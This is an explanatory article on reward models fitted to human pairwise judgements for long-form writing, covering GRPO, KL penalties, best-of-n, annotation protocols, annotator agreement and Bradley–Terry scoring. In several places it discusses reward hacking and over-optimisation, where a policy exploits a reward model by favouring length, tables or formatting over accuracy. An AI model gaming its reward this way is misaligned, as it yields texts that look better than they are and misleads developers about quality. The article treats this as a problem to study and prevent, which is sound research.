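# Reward models trained on human pairwise judgements for long-form writing: what they capture and what they miss

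## What these reward models are and what they are used for

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a text by how likely people are to choose it over another. To build one, developers show people two texts written for the same request and ask which is better. They then fit the model to many thousands of these answers, called pairwise judgements, so that it can score texts nobody has judged. They use the scores to train language models to write better, or to pick the best of several drafts.

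The scores are especially useful for long-form generation, which means producing texts of several hundred to many thousand words, such as reports, long answers, essays and stories. A program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run code against tests, but no similar test can settle whether a report is good. If a town council asks for "a report of about 3,000 words on whether we should replace our 40 diesel buses with electric ones", a program can only check things like the word count and whether the links open.

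People can tell a good report from a bad one, but they do it slowly. In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), contractors took about ten minutes to compare two answers, each only a paragraph long. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely, needs far more scores than people can supply at that pace. A million comparisons would take about 167,000 hours, or some 80 years of full-time work for one person. A single training run can now produce a million outputs in a day, according to a Microsoft AI chart reproduced in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026). A reward model learns from a small number of human judgements and can then score a large number of texts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) collected about 65,000 human judgements to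 train its reward model, then used the model to score a million summaries during reinforcement learning.

### The training loop

Developers call the language model in training the policy. It can already write a passable report before this training begins. The policy writes several reports for each of many requests, and people compare them two at a time. Developers then fit a reward model to these judgements. In the simplest design, the reward model reads the request and one report and outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two such numbers into the probability that people prefer the first report. Training can then continue without people. The policy writes new reports, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy slightly to make high-scoring reports more likely. Developers may later collect judgements on the policy's newer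 reports and repeat the process, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did every week in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

A common learning algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each request the policy writes a group of texts, and each text's reward counts only in relation to the group. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses the simple form, in which a text's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. If the policy writes four bus reports with a mean score of 0.5, a report that scores 0.7 has an advantage of 0.2.

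| Report | Score | Advantage (score minus 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +1.5 |
| B | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | −1.5 | −2.0 |

The update makes A more likely, B slightly more likely and D less likely. C has no effect because its score is exactly average. Even if all four reports were weak, the update would still make the highest-scoring one more likely. Adding ten points to every score would not change the update, which suits a reward model fitted to pairwise judgements because those judgements determine only the differences between scores.

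Training applies a single advantage value to the whole text. If report A scores well but gives the wrong range for an electric bus in its fourth section, the update makes that sentence more likely along with the correct ones. This matters little in a short answer, but a 3,000-word text can contain many errors that are reinforced because the text as a whole scored well.

The original formula in *DeepSeekMath* also divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can exaggerate small differences. If the four reports had scored 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.47, a reader could hardly have told them apart, yet A would still get an advantage of about 1.1 after the division, against 1.2 in the table's group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this as a bias in how much weight different requests receive. It found a second bias from dividing each text's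 contribution by its length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that a long bad text then takes a smaller penalty per token (a word or piece of a word) than a short bad one. So a policy can drift towards longer texts because of how the update is calculated, even if the reward model is neutral about length. Later variants correct both biases, and Baldo and colleagues also leave out the standard deviation. Each step of their training used 32 requests with 16 texts each, so 200 steps produced about 100,000 scored texts.

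Nothing so far stops the policy from moving towards texts unlike any that people judged, where the scores are least reliable. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the policy from before training and charge for moving away from it. The measure of that distance is the KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues wrote the full reward as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the request, y the text and r the reward model's score. The two probabilities are those of the text under the current policy (π) and under the frozen copy (π₀), and β sets the price. Averaged over the texts the policy writes, the logarithm is the KL divergence.

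With β at 0.05, the value in their main runs, a text loses one point of reward when it becomes about 485 million times as likely as before. Small changes can add up to that in a long text, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of thousands of tokens. If the bus report runs to 4,000 tokens, raising each token's probability by about half a percent is enough to lose the point.

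Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from settling on a single kind of text and to keep its output close to the text the reward model was trained on. Staying close guards against over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a rising score still means a better text. The original GRPO applies the penalty separately from the reward so that it does not affect the comparison within the group.

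### Choosing instead of training

A reward model can also improve a policy's output without further training. In best-of-n, the policy writes n drafts for each request, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The extra computation happens during use instead of training, since every request needs n drafts.

Nakano and colleagues compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model for both. They started with a model that had learned to search the web and write answers by imitating people. Human judges preferred the best of 64 answers to that model's ordinary answers 68% of the time. They preferred answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning 58% of the time, and combining the two methods added little. The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference. Browsing 64 times gives more chances of finding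 a good page, and reinforcement learning needs careful tuning. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from the imitation model and its best-of-n selections, so reinforcement learning may have exploited it more easily.

Best-of-n applies only mild optimization pressure. Its KL divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for n = 64. The final policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning reached KL divergences of 14 and 18.

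### Four qualities inside one choice

Someone may prefer one bus report to another for different reasons, including its factuality and its coverage. Factuality is whether the claims in a text are true and supported by its sources. A report that gives electric buses a range of 400 km but cites a test that measured 250 km fails on factuality. Coverage is whether the text contains what the request needs. The council cannot decide without knowing what charging equipment at the depot would cost, so a report that omits this is incomplete even if the rest is accurate.

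Structure is how the parts are ordered and connected. A report has poor structure if, for example, it recommends the purchase in its second section, gives the costs in its sixth, and never relates the two. Presentation is wording, formatting and layout, such as whether the sentences are plain and whether the yearly costs are in a table or scattered through a paragraph. A report that puts invented costs in a well-formatted table does well on presentation but badly on factuality.

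A pairwise judgement reduces all of this to one choice. Stiennon and colleagues give an example, chosen for its difficulty, in which labellers compared two summaries of a post about planning a wedding. One summary conveyed more of the writer's situation but attributed to her a doubt she had not expressed. The other was accurate but missed the main point. Four labellers chose the first and three the second. The reward model learns from these labels, which do not record the trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

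### From video clips to long answers

The method came to language from games and robotics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. Their choices covered less than 1% of what the software did in training. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. The researchers relied on a learned reward model because using people's feedback directly as the reward would be "prohibitively expensive". Four years later, the comparisons of Nakano and colleagues took ten minutes each, more than a hundred times as long.

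In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts. Human judges preferred the output of their smaller feedback-trained model to summaries written by the original posters 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate such summaries. Labellers also rated summaries on separate seven-point scales for coverage (how much of the post's important information the summary included), accuracy (whether its statements appeared in the post) and coherence (how easy it was to read on its own). Feedback training raised all three scores, coverage the most. These scales are similar to the qualities above, although coherence mixes structure with presentation, and a summary of fewer than 48 tokens has little structure to judge.

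Nakano and colleagues moved on to open questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Their model had to quote references as it browsed, so that labellers could check claims against a source without doing the research themselves. They used about 21,500 human comparisons to build a best-of-64 system. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The 56% result is more informative, because imitating the demonstrators would not be expected to produce a preference rate above 50%.

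Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the method to a wide range of requests. About 40 contracted labellers ranked four to nine outputs at a time for some 33,000 prompts. The resulting InstructGPT models followed instructions so much better that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. According to the paper, the preferences used in training were mostly those of the labellers and the researchers who instructed them.

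### Where the method stands in 2026

Learned preferences no longer supply most of the reward in training. In mathematics and code, the standard reward is now a check on whether the answer is correct. Baldo and colleagues attribute part of the growth of reinforcement learning to such checks, because a policy can train against them for much longer before the reward becomes unreliable. For open-ended work, developers increasingly use rubrics as reward functions (*ImpossibleRubrics*, 2026). A rubric is a written list of criteria that a language model applies to each text.

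Some report-writing systems use no human judgements in the reward. *O-Researcher* (2026) trained a model to write research reports with GRPO, and the quality part of its reward came from an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade. The judge scored comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, but did not score factual accuracy as a separate criterion.

One argument for keeping human preferences is that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. Baldo and colleagues argue that preference models "remain valuable" for work such as counselling and creative writing because they can pick up qualities that are hard to put into words. This seems right but incomplete. A council member may rightly prefer a bus report for a reason nobody would have listed in advance, but may also prefer it because it has a table, and a reward model can learn that preference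 just as easily.

Large developers still train on such preferences. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA built a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. NVIDIA trained it on human preferences from the HelpSteer3 dataset and from users of Arena, a chatbot-comparison site, along with synthetic safety data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a successor that uses newly collected preference data. NVIDIA used this successor to train a specialist chat model. The reward was the mean of the successor's scores on separate rubrics, rather than one overall score.

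## How the judgements are collected

The way developers collect pairwise judgements affects every score a reward model later gives. They choose requests, obtain two texts for each, tell annotators how to compare them, record the answers and discard some. They have no standard method. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and wrote that it is unclear how to collect feedback in a way that is "efficient, effective and unbiased", especially for subjective preferences.

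### Requests and candidate texts

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's collection in unusual detail. NVIDIA sampled requests from two public archives of chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and WildChat, to cover a range of topics and languages. Annotators skipped requests they could not or should not judge, such as those for medical, legal or financial advice and those that needed knowledge of events after July 2024. They also skipped requests that called for more than 2,000 words, a limit that would have excluded the council's 3,000-word bus report. Texts in the dataset average 1,695 characters, or roughly 280 English words.

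Language models usually write the candidate texts. NVIDIA used 17 models and took the two texts for each request from different models. *OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) drew two models at random from a pool of 12, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4 so that the pool would produce both good and poor texts. Each of its requests asks for an answer to a question based on web pages, a description of a restaurant based on data, or a summary of a BBC article. The models' texts are short, though the source material can be long.

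Developers can also reuse existing pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and concentrated on correcting the labels. They first tried to generate new texts but could not afford to at that scale. Requests for information or for help with programming account for 73% of their data, and creative writing for 4%.

### Where the rejected text comes from

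A reward model learns only from the differences between the two texts in a pair, so the source of the worse text determines what the model can learn to detect.

Usually, two models each write a response and annotators choose the better one. These pairs contain mistakes that models make in practice, and annotators have to weigh one fault against another. However, the two responses differ in many ways at once. If the more accurate of two bus reports also has more headings, the pair is as much evidence for rewarding headings as for rewarding accuracy. Wang and colleagues point to an extreme case in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. In its mathematics pairs, the preferred answer puts the result in a box and the rejected answer puts it after a heading, so a reward model could choose correctly without checking any mathematics.

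Developers can avoid this by making a damaged copy of a good text. RM-Bench, another test that Wang and colleagues describe, pairs good answers by GPT-4o with copies that contain deliberate errors, some of which change a single word. People then verify that the original is right and the copy wrong. In the bus report, a developer might change only the tested range, from 250 km to 400 km. Length, layout and style stay the same, so a reward model can only get the pair right by detecting the false figure. If the developer instead deleted a section that the request called for, the pair would test coverage. But such pairs cover only the faults that somebody thought to insert, and they never require a choice between an accurate report with a gap and a complete one with an error.

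When an expert edits a draft, the original can also serve as the rejected text. The two versions share most of their content, so the pair mainly shows which wording the editor preferred. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) consider such edits well suited to stylistic revision but not to judging whole stories.

Fein and colleagues inferred preferences from upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in answer to a prompt. In each pair, the preferred story is the one with more votes. Votes are free to collect, and they combine the opinions of many readers. But older stories have had more time to gather votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later. They also required at least ten votes per story and removed pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. The preferred story was the longer one in 65% of the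 remaining pairs, so they removed more pairs until longer and shorter stories were preferred equally often.

These steps mattered more than the amount of data. Small reward models trained on much larger but less carefully filtered versions of the data stopped improving at 65% accuracy without the rule about dates, and at 70% without length balancing. The model trained without length balancing strongly favoured the longer story.

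The votes still partly reflect the taste of one forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had a surprising twist or a joke, while losing ones felt dry or were confusing. Grammatical errors did not generally distinguish the losing stories. A reward model trained on these pairs may learn a lot about what holds a reader's attention, but that would be of limited use in judging a report on, say, diesel buses.

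### Instructing the annotators

Written guidelines settle some conflicts between qualities in advance, such as whether leaving out charging costs is worse than giving a wrong figure. NVIDIA's guidelines rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity and formatting. Within correctness and completeness, annotators consider whether a text does everything the request asked before they consider its factual accuracy. They should normally use length only to break a tie, with a slight preference for the shorter text.

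Such instructions can affect what a reward model learns. NVIDIA asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness when judging computer code. A reward model trained only on those judgements scored 55% on the coding questions of JudgeBench, a test where only correctness counts and guessing gives 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest the instructions as a possible reason for the low score.

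Developers also differ on which tools annotators may use. NVIDIA allowed web searches but prohibited language models. Liu and colleagues allowed both, required a search whenever a judgement depended on facts, and left the final decision to the annotator. For each pair, they also gave annotators notes that a language model had written on what a good answer to the request should contain.

To measure the effect of this help, they had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions. They then added each set to the training data of a reward model that averaged 71.0 points on several benchmarks.

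| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two texts | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes on each pair | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search and language models | 3.2 |

Most of the benefit of human labelling in this experiment depended on giving annotators help. The gain may be larger because many of the benchmarks reward correctness, the quality that searching improves most. Still, annotators who judge only from the text are likely to miss many false claims.

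Annotators in the study by Liu and colleagues spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Five minutes is too short for comparing long reports, because reading two 3,000-word reports at 240 words a minute takes 25 minutes, not counting time spent checking their claims.

### Recording the choice

The simplest kind of judgement is a choice between two texts, with no reasons given. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, collected more than 4,000 such choices from professional screenwriters for the Chinese company Alibaba. Each item gave character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next, followed by two continuations for the screenwriter to choose between.

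The researchers wanted a generative reward model that explains its verdicts, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the missing reasons. They kept an explanation only if Gemini reached the screenwriter's verdict with the stories in both orders. About 1,400 explanations passed, or roughly a third of the pairs, compared with the quarter that would pass if Gemini's verdicts were independent coin flips. Gemini wrote even the explanations that passed, and the screenwriter may have had other reasons for the choice.

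NVIDIA recorded the strength of each preference. Annotators could call either text slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid, but they could not declare a tie. They also wrote short justifications. Wang and colleagues searched these for keywords and found words related to correctness in 49%, coherence in 50%, and length or detail in 31%.

Ratings of preference strength depend partly on who gives them. Annotators from one contractor, Scale AI, mostly called one text "better", while those from another, Translated, more often gave answers close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual requests given to Translated were easier and produced more similar texts. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn a contractor's rating habits as if they were differences in quality.

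A third option is to record separate verdicts for separate qualities. For OpenGenAlign, OpenAI's model o3 did the judging instead of people. It compared each pair on hallucination (claims that the source material does not support), comprehensiveness and verbosity, and then gave an overall preference. It also compared question-answering texts on attribution (whether they cite their sources). Zhang and colleagues instructed o3 to put more weight on hallucination and comprehensiveness, so they decided part of the trade-off themselves. They collected three judgements per pair and used the majority's overall preference as the label. The final training pairs include this label but not the separate verdicts.

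### Filtering disagreements

NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair. It dropped a pair if anyone rejected both texts, and otherwise kept the three judgements closest to each other. It also dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. The label is the average of the three judgements, rounded to a whole number, and NVIDIA did not train on pairs that averaged out to a tie.

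Averaging only the three closest answers can turn a divided vote into a clear one. Suppose five annotators compare two bus reports on NVIDIA's scale, where positive numbers favour the second report, and answer 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The three closest answers, 2, 2 and 1, average 1.67, which rounds to 2. The pair enters training as a clear win for the second report, although two of the five annotators preferred the first.

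Liu and colleagues discarded pairs when annotators could not decide, and prioritised requests with fairly objective answers. Over eight rounds, they extended the human labels by having language models label new pairs after seeing similar examples that people had judged. They trained a reward model on the results, tested it against the human labels, and looked for more pairs like the ones it got wrong. In a final stage without people, they used reward models and language models to decide which of tens of millions of pairs to keep or relabel, which left 26 million.

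Fewer than 500,000 pairs, less than 2% of the final set, went through full human verification. The true number may be much lower, because the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

That small share appears to account for much of the reward model's improvement. In a test of the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the model by 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought almost no gain. Training on rejected pairs with their labels reversed did help, which suggests that many labels in public datasets are wrong, at least by the standards of the benchmarks.

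Filtering also removes cases where people have good reasons to disagree, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may not capture minority preferences. But in their early experiments, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant features such as text format.

### Five datasets compared

| Dataset | Size | Texts | Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
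|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | 40,476 pairs | 1,695 characters on average | Over 6,400 people, 3–5 per pair | Overall preference, with strength | Weighted kappa of 0.89 after filtering |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 data, Liu and colleagues | 26 million pairs after filtering | Most fit within 16,000 tokens, including the conversation | Fewer than 20 people for the verified part; models for most of the rest | Overall preference, guided by notes on each pair | People without AI tools match the verified labels on 81% of objective and 76% of subjective pairs |
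| OpenGenAlign, Zhang and colleagues | 33,000 training pairs | Short answers, descriptions and summaries | The model o3, three times per pair | Up to four criteria, then overall preference | o3 matches the human majority on 81% of 300 pairs |
| LitBench, Fein and colleagues | 43,827 training and 2,480 test pairs | 550 words on average | Reddit users | Nothing specific; they voted as they liked | Trained reward models match 78% of test pairs |
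| Screenwriter pairs, Li and colleagues | Over 4,000 pairs, and a 500-pair test set | Story continuations | Professional screenwriters | Which continuation is better | Trained reward model matches 68% of test pairs |

The figures in the last column measure different things. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. NVIDIA calculated it after removing outlying judgements and disputed pairs, so 0.89 overstates how much its annotators initially agreed. The figures in the last two rows compare a model with people, so they do not show how often people agree with each other.

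The 81% for OpenGenAlign comes from a check in which three people with journalism degrees judged each of 300 pairs. Agreement was lowest, at 77%, for answers to questions. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model that agreed with o3's labels on 86% of their test set, compared with 78% for the best existing reward model. If their model's disagreements with o3 are unrelated to o3's disagreements with people, their model would match people on about 72% of pairs.

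LitBench allows a cleaner comparison between trained reward models and general LLM judges because its labels come from people. The best scalar and generative reward models both reached 78% accuracy. The strongest untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and smaller open models got 56–60%, not far above guessing. Training a generative reward model to write out its reasoning before judging lowered its accuracy to 72%. The untrained judges date from early 2025 or before, so the five-point advantage of the best reward models may not hold against current LLMs.

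The advantage of training on votes also shrank outside Reddit. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their reward model to pick the best and worst of each set. Crowd workers comparing the two preferred the higher-ranked story only 56% of the time. The reward model was trained on human-written stories and the pooled votes of one community, and either difference could explain part of the drop.

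### How disagreement limits accuracy

Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that a separate group of labellers agreed 77% of the time. These rates are now a common reference point, and they imply a limit on how accurate a reward model can be.

Suppose a share p of annotators, at least half, prefers the first of two reports. Two annotators chosen at random agree with probability

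p² + (1 − p)²

A reward model is most accurate when it always chooses the report that most annotators prefer. If every pair divided annotators in the same proportion, 73% agreement between two annotators would mean that about 84% of them prefer the more popular report in each pair. No reward model could then exceed about 84% accuracy on labels from single annotators.

The limit on a reward model's accuracy could be as low as 73%. Annotators might be unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, which also gives 73% agreement. A perfect reward model would then get the unanimous pairs and half of the others right. Other patterns of disagreement give limits between these two cases.

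Collecting more judgements per pair helps only if people tend to prefer the same report. If each annotator has an 84% chance of picking the more popular report, the majority of three picks it 93% of the time, so the highest score a reward model can expect rises from 84% to 93%. When people are evenly split, the majority of three is still equally likely to pick either report. Dropping disputed pairs from a test also raises the highest possible score, but the test then covers only the easier comparisons.

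An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without an agreement rate. The 68% accuracy that Li and colleagues obtained would be close to the limit if two screenwriters agreed on 65% of pairs, but mediocre if they agreed on 90%.

Some disagreement comes from mistakes, and better tools can reduce it. Liu and colleagues relabelled their human-verified pairs using several methods and compared the results with the original labels.

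| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance and similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison favours the last method because its examples come from the same set of human labels. Even so, a larger gap remains on subjective pairs, where there may be no mistake to correct.

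### Whether the labels record preferences at all

The calculation above treats each label as an annotator's sincere preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels are not even that. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses these judgements.) Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. When the political scientist Philip Converse asked people the same political questions months apart, many gave answers that looked almost random.

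The paper distinguishes four kinds of response:

- **Non-attitudes:** the annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- **Constructed preferences:** the annotator forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out, and might form another next week.
- **Measurement artefacts:** the response reflects a failure of the task, such as an annotator misreading it.
- **Genuine preferences:** the response reflects what the annotator values and stays fairly stable.

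Annotators can apply a label consistently without meaning what developers think it means. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive, both would pass a repeat test while judging different qualities.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets where people rate single texts or requests on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which an annotator gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In PluriHarms, whose annotators rate how harmful a request is, 17% of ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of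 requests.

The main proposed remedy is to build checks into data collection. Developers would repeat some items in later sessions, reword others, and vary the order in which texts appear. They could then exclude or down-weight non-attitudes (answers with no real opinion behind them), redesign tasks that people misunderstand, and treat preferences formed during the task with caution. They would apply methods for representing different values only to disagreements that remain after these checks. Developers would need interviews or statistical comparisons between groups to find out whether people interpret a criterion differently.

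One objection to this argument is that its evidence comes from rating scales, which are easier to use inconsistently than a choice between two texts. Someone may give a bus report 60 on Monday and 80 on Friday, yet prefer it to the same alternative on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one text is clearly better.

Indifference also does little harm to pairwise data if annotators with no preference choose at random. About half will pick each text, and a reward model fitted to their choices will correctly learn to score the two about equally. If annotators instead break ties using an irrelevant cue, the reward model learns that cue. NVIDIA deliberately introduces such a cue by instructing annotators to favour the shorter of two tied texts, so a reward model trained on their choices learns to prefer shorter texts.

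Ghafouri and colleagues argue against relying on a large dataset to cancel out annotators' errors, or on a better statistical model of annotator noise to absorb them, because the errors lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. This is their strongest evidence against simple averaging, but high ratings could also produce consistency, because a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

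They also argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persist among annotators who pass attention checks. They leave open whether using these checks to filter or reweight labels would produce a better reward model.

Another objection is that repeating judgements takes time. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating only a small subset of items, which adds little work when each takes a minute. But each repeated comparison of two 3,000-word reports adds at least 25 minutes of reading. Yet the checks seem most necessary for long texts, since an annotator who rereads the same two reports may notice different things and choose differently for that reason alone.

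## From comparisons to a score

A scalar reward model, also known as a sequence classifier, gives each text a single number. Developers build it from an existing language model. As a language model reads, it turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which reflects that token and all the tokens before it. It would normally use the last hidden state to predict the next token. Developers replace this final step with a small output layer that produces a score. *CRISP* (2026), whose reward models judge whether an answer is culturally appropriate, gives the formula

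r(x, y) = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state at the last token of the text, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The output layer starts with random weights, so its first scores are meaningless. Training then adjusts both the output layer and the language model beneath it.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To train on pairwise judgements, developers need a formula that connects scores to choices. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, assigns every item a positive strength p. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

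P(A preferred) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

An item with strength 3 would beat an item with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Reward models output the logarithm of the strength, so a score can be any number, positive or negative. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows, substituting p = eʳ and dividing through by the first term gives

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

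The sigmoid function, σ, turns any difference between two scores into a probability. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the same formula by treating each text's score as uncertain and assuming that the difference between two scores follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution.

Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the loss

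−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

averaged over all pairs. Suppose the reward model gives two bus reports scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.69 that people prefer the first. If the annotator did prefer it, the loss is 0.37. The table also shows other cases, along with the strength of the push that widens the gap between the scores, which equals one minus the probability.

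| Preferred report's score | Rejected report's score | Probability of this choice | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 6.2 | 5.4 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

A choice changes the model most when it contradicts the current scores, and very little when the model already gave it a high probability. If many people judge the same pair, the changes cancel out when the predicted probability matches the share who chose each report. A score gap of 0.8 fits a 69% majority, a gap of about 1.7 fits an 84% majority, and an even split moves the two scores toward each other.

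The gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose one text, which can differ from how much better they think it is. If two reports are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, almost everyone will prefer the clean copy, and the gap will grow large even though the fault is trivial. For Llama 2, Meta tried to account for the strength of each preference by subtracting a margin from the gap in the loss, so that training pushed the scores of strongly preferred texts further ahead. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most developers reduce graded judgements to a plain choice.

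### Why scores do not compare across requests

The last row of the table adds 5 to both scores, and nothing changes. The two texts in a training pair nearly always answer the same request, so a developer could add 5 to the score of every bus report and subtract 3 from the score of every wedding summary without changing the loss. A bus report with a score of 1.2 is therefore not necessarily better than a wedding summary with a score of 0.9.

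A fixed threshold, such as publishing any report that scores above 2, has the same problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single score can't be read as a probability without an additional calibration step. GRPO and best-of-n avoid the problem because they only compare texts written for the same request. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyses another option, which is to have people compare texts written for different requests. However, annotators would probably struggle to compare a bus report with a short story.

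According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the formula also assumes that no comparison ends in a tie and that preferences form a consistent order. Suppose people prefer report A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its coverage, and C to A for its layout, each by two to one. No three scores can reproduce these preferences. The best fit gives all three reports the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every pair.

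### What one label leaves out

Suppose report A gives the correct range for an electric bus but omits the cost of charging equipment, while report B includes the cost but gives the wrong range. A simple reward model might add f points for the correct range and c points for the cost. A's score minus B's is then f − c, and annotators' choices between the two reports can reveal only this difference.

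If the annotators split evenly, the best fit is f = c. Three points for each quality would fit, but so would zero, and the reward model would then ignore both false figures and missing sections. To tell these cases apart, developers need other pairs in which the reports differ in only one of the two qualities.

Qualities that occur together, such as accuracy and neat tables, are just as hard to separate. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) argue that compressing several criteria into one comparison can lead a model to favour superficial features such as length or politeness.

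The label also doesn't record where the deciding fault was. A 3,000-word report has perhaps 150 sentences, and nothing in the training data marks the one with the false range. The reward model can learn which sentences matter only from patterns across thousands of pairs.

An overall score can hide a narrow advantage in the same way. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test for reward models that score research reports, describes two reports on how the world's wealthiest governments invest. An LLM judge scored them separately on several qualities, and the better report led mostly on insight and depth. A single label for this pair would also count in favour of everything else in the winning report.

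### Separate scores for separate qualities

Developers can instead train a reward model for each quality. They collect separate judgements on which report is more accurate, which is more complete, and so on. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model to each set and add the scores using weights they choose. A single model with several outputs can also produce all the scores. *ENCORE* (2025) describes this design for safety rules, with one output per rule and a final layer of fixed weights.

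The weights can decide which text wins. The scores below are invented.

| | Factuality | Coverage | Structure | Presentation | Equal weights | Factuality doubled | Coverage doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Report B | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Annotators who give a single overall label make this trade-off themselves, and developers never see it. Separate scores require developers to choose the weights, but developers can then inspect and change them. In the evaluation method that *DeepResearch RewardBench* takes from an earlier benchmark, a language model sets new weights for every task, and these are averaged over several attempts.

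When scores for separate qualities are added with equal weights, some can still influence the total more than others. The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores grows with annotator agreement, so a quality that annotators judge consistently will produce larger gaps than one they disagree about, and will dominate the sum. Developers can reduce this effect by rescaling the scores first, as *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) does before it combines a writing score, learned from manual labels, with rewards for length and format.

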